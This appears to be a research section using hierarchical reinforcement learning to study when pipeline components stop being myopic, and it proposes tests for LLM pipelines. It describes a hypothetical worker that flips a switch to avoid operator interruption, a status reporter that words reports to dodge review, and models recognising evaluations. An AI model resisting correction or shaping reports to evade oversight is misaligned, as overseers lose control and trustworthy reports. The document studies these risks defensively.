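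## Hierarchical reinforcement learning as a test case

It is hard to measure how much a language-model component lowers its own score to help a later component, because that score usually depends on a grader's judgment. Hierarchical reinforcement learning, which splits one agent into levels, offers a smaller version of the problem with exact scores.

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a manager sets a subgoal every few steps. A worker chooses the individual actions and earns reward for reaching the subgoal. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, describes how the manager learns from the reward for the whole task. The worker therefore has a shorter horizon than the manager. If the subgoal is a position in a simulated maze, an experimenter can calculate the worker's local score with a formula and count the moves it spends on anything other than reaching that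 position.

Whether the worker's horizon stays short depends on what its reward includes. Since the early 1990s, researchers have rewarded workers only for reaching the subgoal, only for performance on the whole task, or for a mixture of the two.

### Hiding the manager's reward

In the oldest design, the worker does not receive the task's reward. Dayan and Hinton (1992), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, built a hierarchy of managers and sub-managers for a simple maze. The managers learned which tasks to set, and the sub-managers learned to carry them out. A sub-manager did not need to understand its commands at first. It only had to learn which behaviour earned reward under each command. As the hierarchy learned the maze, it explored more efficiently than ordinary single-level Q-learning.

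One of the two main principles in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* is reward hiding. A manager rewards a sub-manager for carrying out a command, whether or not the result satisfies the level above the manager. A sub-manager that ignores its command earns nothing, even if it happens to help that higher level. The sub-manager therefore gets no credit for later results, although the manager can still influence it through commands.

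Hiding the reward from workers need not make the system worse. In *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Ahilan and Dayan (2019) rewarded several workers, acting at the same time, for achieving a manager's subgoals. This did substantially better than cooperative methods with a shared reward, and its advantage was clearest as the systems grew. The result held only when the manager had an adequate set of subgoals to choose from. This matters because a worker that doesn't see the reward contributes only through the subgoals the manager can set.

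### Options trained on the whole task

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced options, routines that an agent follows for a period of time. An option consists of the situations in which it can start, a policy for choosing actions, and a rule that gives the probability of ending in each situation. A separate policy over options acts as the manager. It selects an option and, when that option ends, selects another.

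This definition does not specify what an option should be rewarded for. Sutton and colleagues proposed subgoals as a way to improve options. Much of the later work involved finding useful subgoals and then training a policy to reach each one.

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) dropped the subgoals in *The Option-Critic Architecture*. Their method is a form of joint training that uses no local score. It trains the options' policies and ending rules to raise the return of the whole task, while the policy over options learns alongside them. The designer specifies only the number of options. The paper contrasts this with subgoal methods, which optimize each option's own reward and ignore how a change would affect the overall objective.

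The first test of option-critic used a grid of four rooms connected by doorways, where a third of all moves failed at random. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, which moved to another room after 1,000 episodes. Averaged over 350 runs, option-critic recovered from this change faster than two methods without options. Its options tended to end near doorways, which designers of earlier systems had often chosen as subgoals by hand. In this small task, training on the final result alone produced a sensible division of labour.

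The division often breaks down in larger tasks. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero et al., 2017) describes two ways this happens when options are trained end to end. Either one option takes over the whole task, or the policy over options switches between them at every step and so controls the behaviour in detail.

The second problem follows from how option-critic trains the ending rule. Let $\beta_\omega(s)$ be the probability that option $\omega$ ends on arriving in situation $s$, and let $\vartheta$ be one of the weights that determine it. The gradient of the return is an average of terms of the form

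$$-\frac{\partial \beta_\omega(s)}{\partial \vartheta}\, A(s,\omega), \qquad A(s,\omega) = Q(s,\omega) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,\omega)$ is the value of continuing with the current option, and $V(s)$ is the value of choosing again. If the manager always picks the best option, $V(s)$ is the highest of the options' values, so $A$ is never positive. Training then never favours a lower probability of ending, and it raises the probability wherever another option has even a slightly higher estimated value. Switching carries no penalty, and choosing every action separately is enough to solve any task, so there is no incentive in the return to keep an option going.

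Bacon and colleagues countered this by adding 0.01 to $A$. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) justified such a margin as a deliberation cost, a penalty $\eta$ on each switch that represents the effort of choosing again. The ending rule then depends on $A + \eta$. Suppose continuing is worth 5.00 and the best alternative is worth 5.02. Without the penalty, $A$ is −0.02, so the option becomes more likely to end. With $\eta = 0.03$, the sum is +0.01, so the option becomes less likely to end.

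Long options also spread the cost over more steps. If an option continues with probability $\kappa$ after each step, the average cost per step is $(1-\gamma\kappa)\eta$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this average is $\eta$ for an option that always ends after one step and about $0.11\eta$ for one that continues with probability 0.9.

Harb and colleagues tried this on four Atari games. Without the charge, the probability that an option would end rose quickly to 100 percent. With it, options in the maze game Amidar lasted a long time and ended mainly at intersections, where the agent had a choice to make. The best of nine settings raised the score from 512 to 880 on Amidar, from 1,950 to 8,700 on Asterix, from 395 to 430 on Breakout and from 2,625 to 20,100 on Hero. But the scores varied erratically between neighbouring settings, and one setting scored 0 on Hero, so the best results probably overstate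 the benefit. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) replaces the fixed charge with a learned one that depends on the situation and the option.

A deliberation cost keeps the components separate, but it does not make them myopic. It makes options run longer without changing the horizon of their training. Even an option that ends after one step is trained on every reward until the end of the episode.

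### FeUdal Networks and the meaning of a subgoal

FeUdal Networks returned to Dayan and Hinton's design with neural networks, but hid less of the reward. The manager outputs a goal $g$, which is a direction in a learned description of the situation. Over the next $c$ steps, ten in most of the experiments, the worker earns a goal reward for moving in that direction:

$$r^I_t = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i})$$

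The cosine is 1 if the situation changed in the direction of the manager's goal, 0 if it changed at right angles to it, and −1 if it changed in the opposite direction. The worker learns from $R + \alpha R^I$, where $R$ is the return from the task itself, $R^I$ is the return from the goal reward, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1.

The task's reward therefore reaches the worker directly, but a shorter horizon can limit its effect. In most of the Atari experiments, the worker's discount factor was 0.95, so a reward 100 steps away counted for 0.6 percent of its full value. At 0.99, a discount factor used for the manager, the same reward would count for 37 percent.

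The manager learns only from the task's reward, and no gradient passes to it from the worker. Vezhnevets and colleagues could have trained both together by passing the worker's gradient back through the goals, but they argued that the goals would then lose all meaning and become mere internal variables. The same concern applies to two jointly trained language-model components whose messages drift from ordinary usage.

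To test their design, they trained a version with the same network in which the worker's gradients also trained the goals. It performed significantly worse than the standard version. However, it also lacked the local goal reward, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the gradients from the effect of removing that reward.

Another version trained the worker on the goal reward alone, as Dayan and Hinton had proposed. It did better than the other variants in that comparison but worse than the standard version, so the worker benefited from some of the task's reward. The best mix of the two rewards depended on the game. Scores on Gravitar and Amidar rose with the weight on the goal reward, but a lower weight was best on some other games.

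The standard system did especially well on Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many traps and few rewards. It solved the first room in fewer than 200 million steps, compared with more than 300 million for an ordinary recurrent network, and later scored up to 2,600 points. Two of its learned goals were close to a ladder and a key, which earlier researchers had chosen by hand as subgoals. The manager had learned to set the key as a goal, so the worker did not have to predict that the key would be useful.

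### HIRO and the changing worker

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, used positions as subgoals instead of learned directions. Their method, HIRO, controls a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. Every few steps the manager specifies a change in the position of the body and limbs, $g_t$. The worker's reward is the negative distance between the requested position and the one it reaches:

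$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert$$

If a step leaves the ant 3 units west and 4 units south of the requested position, the worker's reward is −5. The task's own reward goes only to the manager.

The way HIRO records training data also limits the worker's horizon. The worker looks ahead within a subgoal, because its value estimate includes future distances to that subgoal. But for each recorded step, HIRO stores the current subgoal, adjusted for the movement so far, as the subgoal for the next step, so the worker learns as if its current subgoal would last indefinitely. If HIRO stored the manager's actual next subgoal instead, the worker could earn credit for finishing one subgoal in a convenient position for the next, even without a share of the task's reward.

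As the worker learns, its response to a given subgoal changes. Suppose the manager asks for 5 units east, but the untrained worker moves the ant 1 unit north, where it happens to earn a reward. The stored record credits that reward to the command "5 east". Once the worker has learned to follow commands, the same command moves the ant 5 units east, so the old record misleads the manager. Earlier designs mostly avoided this problem by learning only from fresh runs, which requires far more experience.

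HIRO instead replaces the stored command with whichever of ten candidate goals would make the current worker most likely to take the recorded actions. Here that is probably something close to "1 north". The candidates are the original goal, the change that actually occurred, and eight random variations on that change. The manager then learns the value of the movement under a command that would make the current worker produce it.

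Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on tasks that require foresight. In Ant Push, a movable block stands between the ant and its target. If the ant heads straight for the target, it pushes the block into its own way, so it has to go around to the left and push the block aside first. In Ant Fall, the ant has to push a block into a chasm and use it to cross. HIRO reached the target in 99 percent of attempts in a maze, 92 percent in Ant Push and 66 percent in Ant Fall, averaged over ten training runs. A version with three of the main features of FeUdal Networks scored zero on all three tasks. An agent without a hierarchy made almost no progress.

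Without relabelling, HIRO still did quite well on the easier tasks but clearly worse on Ant Push and Ant Fall. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) also found that relabelling sped up learning in an ant maze, and that HIRO's method worked better than one that relabels goals in hindsight.

Freezing the worker also solves the problem of outdated records. Nachum and colleagues trained a worker on random goals for two million steps, froze it, and then trained the manager alone. This did better than HIRO on Ant Gather, where the ant uses much the same movements throughout to collect apples and avoid bombs. It did worse on the harder navigation tasks, whose stages require different movements. How much freezing hurts performance therefore depends on whether the component's job stays the same.

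HIRO can carry out far-sighted plans even though its worker never receives the task's reward. This is compatible with the finding that some of that reward helped the worker in FeUdal Networks. HIRO's goals are positions, which can express every detour the ant needs, whereas the learned directions in FeUdal Networks may leave out something useful. Nachum and colleagues' main comparisons also did not include a worker trained on a mixture of the task's reward and the reward for reaching goals, which might have done better still.

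Training only on the task's reward worked worse in these environments. Nachum and colleagues tried several versions of option-critic, and none performed reasonably. They thought the main reason was that its sub-policies had to learn to walk from the task's reward alone. For a skill such as walking, a local reward can be more effective than the task's reward as well as more myopic.

### The doorway and the key

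A small invented gridworld shows how much of the manager's reward a worker must receive before it looks beyond its subgoal. The worker starts four squares west of a doorway. A key lies two squares north of the midpoint of the direct path, so fetching it lengthens the walk from 4 moves to 8. A chest that only the key opens is twenty moves beyond the doorway.

The manager earns 1 when the chest opens, but asks only for the doorway. The worker earns 1 for reaching the doorway, plus a share $w$ of the manager's reward. Assume that there are no other rewards, and that the worker cannot come back for the key. If a reward after $n$ moves counts as $\gamma^n$, the direct path is worth $\gamma^4$ to the worker and the detour is worth $\gamma^8 + w\gamma^{28}$. The worker does better with the detour when

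$$w > \frac{\gamma^4 - \gamma^8}{\gamma^{28}} = \gamma^{-24} - \gamma^{-20}$$

The threshold is 0.64 with $\gamma = 0.95$ and 0.05 with $\gamma = 0.99$. For a detour of $d$ extra moves, the threshold is $\gamma^{-20}(\gamma^{-d} - 1)$. The table gives some values.

| Extra moves to fetch the key | $\gamma = 0.90$ | $\gamma = 0.95$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any positive share | Any positive share | Any positive share |
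| 2 | 1.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 4.31 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 10.88 | 1.42 | 0.10 |

A worker rewarded only for reaching the doorway ($w = 0$) has no incentive to detour for the key. If the key lies on an equally short route, fetching it adds no moves, so any positive share of the manager's reward is enough to make the worker fetch it. At $\gamma = 0.90$, even a worker that receives the manager's whole reward ($w = 1$) leaves the key behind if fetching it takes two extra moves.

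Without discounting, every threshold in the table falls to zero, because arriving late no longer reduces the worker's reward. The designer would have to penalize time directly. For instance, if each move carried a penalty of 0.05, the four extra moves would add 0.20, and the worker would fetch the key only if its share exceeded 0.20.

The manager can also get the worker to fetch the key without giving it a share of the reward, by setting the key's square as the first subgoal and the doorway as the second. If the manager can set only doorways as subgoals, the worker must plan beyond its current subgoal for the system to open the chest. Sharing the manager's reward with the worker therefore improves performance most when the manager's subgoals are too coarse.

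### Measuring the loss of myopia

The option-critic, FeUdal Networks and HIRO papers evaluate their methods mainly by scores, learning speed and what the options or goals look like. These measures do not show how much subgoal reward a worker would give up to help with a later subgoal. The doorway and the key could be used to test this directly.

An experimenter would train workers from the same initial weights with different shares, such as 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.2 and 1, under a fixed manager that always sets the doorway as the goal. The experimenter would then vary the key's position to find the longest detour each worker will take. The table lists the detours expected from a worker that has learned perfectly. A worker that takes only shorter ones may not have learned the link between the key and the chest, because the reward comes more than twenty moves later.

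Some of the rooms should have a chest that opens without a key, and a colour shown at the start should mark those rooms. A worker that fetches the key only when the chest requires it is responding to the later step, while one that always fetches it may just have learned to fetch keys regardless of the chest.

The experimenter could then open other reward paths one at a time while keeping $w$ at 0. One version would train many workers and keep those whose managers earned the most reward. Another would let the manager and the worker share weights. If the manager also learns, the experimenter should count only the detours that no subgoal required. These are easy to identify when subgoals are positions, as in HIRO.

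A further variation would test whether the worker learns to avoid correction. Suppose the chest needs no key, but in one run out of ten an operator stops the agent in the next room and the manager earns nothing. The agent can prevent this by flipping a switch located where the key used to be. The direct path is now worth $\gamma^4 + 0.9w\gamma^{24}$ to the worker, and the detour is still worth $\gamma^8 + w\gamma^{28}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the worker does better by flipping the switch only if its share $w$ exceeds about 0.80, sixteen times the threshold for fetching the key. With $\gamma = 0.95$, no share is large enough, because the delay reduces the manager's expected discounted reward by more than the risk of being stopped does.

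Preparation can therefore appear at much smaller shares than resistance to correction does, at least when interruptions are rare. The difference would shrink if the operator intervened more often or the switch were closer to the path.

### Planners and executors

Language-model systems have a similar structure, with planners in place of managers and executors in place of workers. Li and colleagues describe a common arrangement for research tasks, in which a coordinator between the two levels assigns and checks the work. They say that training only the planner, as most researchers do, shortens the runs, reduces their variance and gives a cleaner learning signal.

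Researchers have nevertheless begun training both levels. Zhang lists M-GRPO, which adapts the policy-gradient method GRPO to a hierarchy of language-model agents, and MATPO, which trains one model in two roles. Dr. MAS addresses the instability of training several agents with GRPO. In Zhang's collection, 10 works use a shared reward, 15 use a hybrid of several kinds, and only 4 use individual rewards. Workers rewarded at least partly for the team's result therefore seem more common than workers whose reward does not depend on it, though Zhang warns against treating these counts as estimates for the whole field.

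The thresholds in the gridworld suggest that even a small share of this kind could matter. In a pipeline such as MMOA-RAG, which does not discount the final reward, training rewards an early component for any detour that improves the result, unless the component's local score penalizes the extra work.

The problem of the changing worker also carries over. If a searcher has improved since a run was stored, the planner's instruction in that run may no longer lead to the same queries. Methods that learn only from fresh runs largely avoid this, but filtered fine-tuning and fitted local rewards can end up relying on outdated runs. A version of HIRO's remedy seems possible, since a language model can compute how likely its recorded outputs would be under a different instruction. The hard part would be finding good candidate instructions, because there is no simple equivalent of the distance the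 ant actually moved.

Methods for deciding when a component should stop are less developed for language models than for options. As of May 2026, Zhang had found no method in the collection that explicitly trained this decision by reinforcement learning. Results from option-critic suggest that training it on the final result alone may produce planners that interrupt their executors after every step, or executors that take over the whole task. Including the cost of extra model calls in the reward would discourage constant switching.

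Other parts of the comparison are weaker. HIRO can calculate its worker's local score from two positions, but an executor's report usually needs a grader. HIRO's worker and manager also have separate policies, whereas one language model often plays both roles.

Pretraining makes the largest difference. A gridworld worker only learns that a key is useful if training rewards it for the result, but a language model has already learned what keys are for in pretraining. An executor could therefore fetch the key even when $w = 0$, just because the planner's instruction mentioned the locked chest. To find out whether joint training caused the detour, an experimenter would have to vary both what the executor reads and its reward.

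## Testing whether a trained component is still myopic

In a gridworld, an experimenter can count the extra moves a worker makes to prepare for a later subgoal. Language-model pipelines have no equivalent count, so their builders must infer preparation from comparisons. They can replace a component's partner, compare outputs with equal local scores, change what the component knows about later steps, or retrain it without the outcome reward.

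### Replacing the partner

If two components have co-adapted, each should work less well with a component it wasn't trained with. Researchers who study cooperation between learning agents measure this with cross-play, in which they pair agents from separate training runs. They compare the cross-play score with the self-play score, which agents get with their original training partners.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and earn a point if they choose the same one. Agents that train together settle on a lever and score every time, but agents from separate runs usually settle on different levers. The same thing happened in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and depend on each other's hints. Out of a possible 25 points, agents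 averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method. One agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", which an agent from another run read as "play your second card".

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, randomly relabels the colours for each player during training so that a convention cannot depend on a particular colour. Combined with an extra task of predicting which cards are playable, it raised the cross-play score to 22.07, while the self-play score was 24.06. At least in this game, agents could give up most of their private conventions without losing points.

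If a component scores poorly with a stranger (a partner it was not trained with), that does not show that joint training caused the misfit. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), language models played a game they had not been trained to play together. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. With no agreed code, removing the wall is the best choice. But Gemini 3 Pro switched the light on to mean "cat", and GPT-5.2 read it as "dog". In a signalling game described in *For Your Eyes Only* (2026), pairs of different models succeeded 53 to 83 percent of the time. A replacement test on a pipeline therefore needs a control, and the stranger should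 preferably come from the same base model as the original partner.

In this hypothetical test, a summarizer and an answerer were trained jointly. The stranger is an answerer trained separately, and the control is a summarizer trained only on a local score. Each figure is the share of 400 pass-or-fail tasks that the pair passed.

| Summarizer | Answerer from the joint run | Stranger |
|---|---|---|
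| Jointly trained | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Locally trained | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The jointly trained summarizer loses 0.18 when the answerer changes, while the locally trained one gains 0.01. The difference between these changes is the interaction:

$$(0.80 - 0.62) - (0.60 - 0.61) = 0.19$$

If each cell uses different tasks, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.62 \times 0.38 + 0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.61 \times 0.39}{400}} \approx 0.047$$

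The interaction is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of tasks. The control also shows that the stranger answers about as well as the original, whereas the replacement retrievers in the MMOA-RAG experiment did not match the original retriever in quality.

This standard error leaves out the differences between training runs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, found that three of the eight runs of one implementation of Other-Play produced noticeably weaker agents. Builders should therefore repeat the whole experiment with several training runs. Eight runs form 28 pairs, but these are not 28 independent observations, because each run appears in seven of them. Wolski and colleagues use each run in only one pair when they calculate the error.

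The test result also depends on which unfamiliar partners are used. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) distinguishes ordinary cross-play from held-out cross-play, in which the partners come from other training methods. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with their training partners and 17.36 with agents from other runs, but only 12.18 in teams that included Clone Bot, a different kind of agent. Smaller differences between partners may not matter. Wolski and colleagues varied the programming details of Other-Play and found that agents averaged 4.85 when paired across implementations and 4.89 when paired across runs of the same implementation. They tested only one game and one method, so builders of language-model pipelines cannot assume that partners from another run of their own training will be different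 enough.

The interaction does not show which component adapted, so the summarizer could still be myopic unless the answerer stayed frozen during training.

Replacement also misses preparation that helps every partner. If the jointly trained summarizer had scored 0.79 with the stranger, the interaction would have been only 0.02, even though the summarizer would have raised the stranger's score by 0.18. Such general help is quite plausible. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) trained a small model to suggest useful concepts to one answering model. Its suggestions also helped a larger model from another family, and worked better than the concepts the larger model produced for itself. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) trained a model to write prompts for a frozen partner, with the partner's accuracy as the only performance reward, and reports that the prompts also improved a model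 six times larger and some models from other families.

Some published experiments on language-model teams include a replacement, but none seems to have all four cells of the table. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) jointly trained two small models to plan paths on a grid, one by using tools and the other by checking the results and acting. The pair solved 96 percent of the problems, but only 6 percent when the researchers swapped the models' roles. The drop mainly shows specialization, because each model had to do a job it had not learned. Replacing one model with a stranger that had learned the same job separately would have tested co-adaptation better.

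Builders often want co-adaptation. In *JADE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a planner and its executors together so that the planner would learn what the executors could do and the executors would learn to follow its plans. Their system, based on a model with seven billion parameters, outperformed systems that used the much stronger GPT-4o without joint training. That comparison can't show how much of the advantage came from the components adapting to each other, because joint training also made each component better at its own work.

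### Comparing outputs with equal local scores

If a component prepares its outputs in ways that help any partner, this can still show up in how it chooses between outputs that its local grader rates equally. To check for this, a tester samples several summaries of the same passages and keeps pairs with the same local score. The tester then runs the answerer many times on each summary to find which one leads to better answers, and checks whether the summarizer is more likely to write that one. The tester can calculate this preference directly from token probabilities if they are available, and otherwise has to estimate it from repeated samples.

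The model may have preferred the helpful wording before joint training began, so the tester should measure how far training changed the preference. An idealized case shows how large a change to expect. Suppose training maximizes the local score plus $\gamma$ times the outcome reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from the starting model, as in MMOA-RAG. For two outputs with equal local scores, fully converged training changes the log-odds of choosing $A$ over $B$ by

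$$\frac{\gamma\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[R \mid A] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid B]\bigr)}{\beta}$$

With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, an output that would otherwise be chosen half the time is chosen 95 percent of the time if it raises the success rate by 30 percentage points, but only 55 percent of the time if it raises it by 2 points. A tester would need about 400 independent choices to distinguish 55 percent from 50 by two standard errors, and thousands of reruns to establish which wording was better. The test is therefore most practical for preparation with a large effect.

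A coarse grader can give equal marks to summaries that differ in accuracy, so the tester should use a second grader or have people check some pairs. The test also misses any preparation that the grader rewards.

Testing only equal pairs also misses cases in which a component gives up some of its own score. By including unequal pairs, the tester can estimate how many points of local score the component gives up for a given improvement in the final result. That estimate would be the closest equivalent to the detour's length in the gridworld.

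C3 and Optimas rerun the later components from alternative outputs, so their users have already collected much of the data for this test. They would still need a local score that doesn't depend on the final result. No one seems to have published the test on a jointly trained pipeline.

### Changing what follows

A tester can also disconnect the answerer and tell the summarizer, truthfully, that no other component will receive its summary. If the summarizer had been wording its summaries to help the answerer, the wording may now change. The tester only needs to control the summarizer's input and see its output, so the test works even on a commercial model whose weights are secret.

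The outputs will probably change, because a language model may put less detail into a summary that nobody will use. The tester should therefore score the new summaries twice, once with the local grader and once by passing copies to the answerer after the summarizer has finished. (The notice must be worded so that this later scoring does not make it false, for example by referring only to the current run.) New summaries that are just as accurate but less useful to the answerer suggest that the summarizer had been adapting to the answerer. A locally trained copy should receive the same notice, since a general-purpose model may respond to the notice without any joint training.

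The test misses fixed habits. For example, the planner may keep ending its output with "answer in one word" even when there is no answerer. An unchanged output is therefore weak evidence that a component is myopic.

A tester can check the status reporter more directly by arranging a run with no reviewer on duty and telling the reporter so. If the reporter then describes faults plainly, it had probably been wording its earlier reports to avoid a review. This test is more relevant to correction than the others because it changes only whether correction can happen.

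Such a notice may also reveal that the run is a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found that leading models could distinguish evaluations from real use well above chance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this has become more common. A reporter that recognized the test might write plainly in every version of it, and the tester would see no difference.

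Small changes in wording can have large effects even when a model does not recognize a test. In the game with the cat and the dog, GPT-5.2, playing Alice, removed the wall about 75 percent of the time. When Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical copy of itself, the figure fell to about 5 percent. Some models also changed their behaviour when the researchers renamed the light signals or translated the instructions into German, although the payoffs stayed the same. A tester should try several wordings of the notice and put it where the component normally finds such information, such as a field that names the next recipient.

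Earlier tests of single language models made similar comparisons, such as the test whose prompts implied that a phrase would be repeated. Farquhar and colleagues' changed-nationality test also altered one fact and held the rest constant, but it showed what the summaries conveyed, not whether the summarizer was responding to later steps. Telling a component of a jointly trained pipeline that no steps follow it appears to have been proposed but not tried.

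### Retraining on the local score

The most direct way to find out what the outcome reward taught a component is to train a copy without that reward. The copy should start from the same weights and receive the same data and amount of training, but learn only from the local score. Builders then compare the two versions' outputs, local scores and effects on the final result. They also need at least two locally trained copies, because two runs of the same training can differ by chance.

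Wu and colleagues' myopia gap is the clearest model for this test. The myopic version of GPT-2 predicted better than the ordinary one at the beginning of a text, where it could devote all its computation to the next token. It predicted worse later in the text, where it lacked information that earlier positions could have prepared. Testers could look for a similar pattern in a pipeline, where removing the outcome reward might improve an early component's own work but make later components less successful.

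Wu and colleagues point out that their gap combines an improvement in present predictions with a loss in future ones. These effects can cancel out, so a small gap is compatible with a lot of preparation. Suppose retraining raises a summarizer's local score by 0.09 and lowers the final score by 0.10. The sum of the two scores falls by only 0.01, although the summarizer has changed considerably. Builders should therefore report the two scores separately.

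They also have to decide whether to keep the answerer from the joint run or retrain it. The old answerer may do badly with the new summarizer only because it was trained on the old summarizer's wording. A retrained answerer may learn to make up for what the new summaries lack. Testing both summarizers with a stranger avoids the first problem. In the invented example, the stranger scored 0.62 with the jointly trained summarizer and 0.61 with the locally trained one, so nearly all of the benefit of joint training depended on the original answerer.

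Retraining cannot detect preparation that both versions inherited from the starting model. It can also miss preparation when the local score itself reflects later results, as Math-Shepherd's step scores do. Outsiders rarely have the starting weights, training data and compute that retraining requires.

Researchers have nevertheless come closer to running this test than to running the equal-score or changed-future tests. Farquhar and colleagues compared language models trained with and without credit for later rewards, but only on two-step tasks. Mao and colleagues trained their more realistic memory system with and without the outcome reward, but they compared scores and did not check the stored facts for signs of preparation.

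Other comparisons changed too much at once. Zhao and colleagues also trained their two path-planning agents separately, each to solve the whole problem alone. Working together, these agents solved 16 percent of the problems, compared with 96 percent after joint training, but the separate training had not used a local score to teach each agent its role in the team. In *PilotRL* (2025), a separately trained planner and executor did 5.63 percent worse than a single model that learned both jobs together. That difference may come from sharing one model as well as from joint training.

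### Access and published use

| Test | What the tester needs | Closest published use |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Other partners that can do the same job, a locally trained control and several training runs | Partner changes in MMOA-RAG and E3-ORCH, without the full set of controls |
| Equal local scores | An independent local grader, many reruns of later components and preferably token probabilities | None on a jointly trained pipeline |
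| Changed future | Control over what the component reads and where its output goes | Prompt comparisons with single language models |
| Retraining | Starting weights, training data, a local grader and the computation to train again | Wu and colleagues' language models, MONA's two-step tasks and Mao and colleagues' memory system |

A builder can learn more by combining tests. Suppose a summarizer was trained with a frozen answerer and shows a large interaction in the replacement test. If its summaries stay the same when it is told that no further step follows, it has probably acquired fixed habits that suit that answerer. If its summaries change and a locally trained copy's do not, joint training has probably taught it to use information about later steps. Such a component could adjust to a new reviewer or a new rule for triggering reviews without further training, so it deserves closer study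 before builders let it report on its own work.
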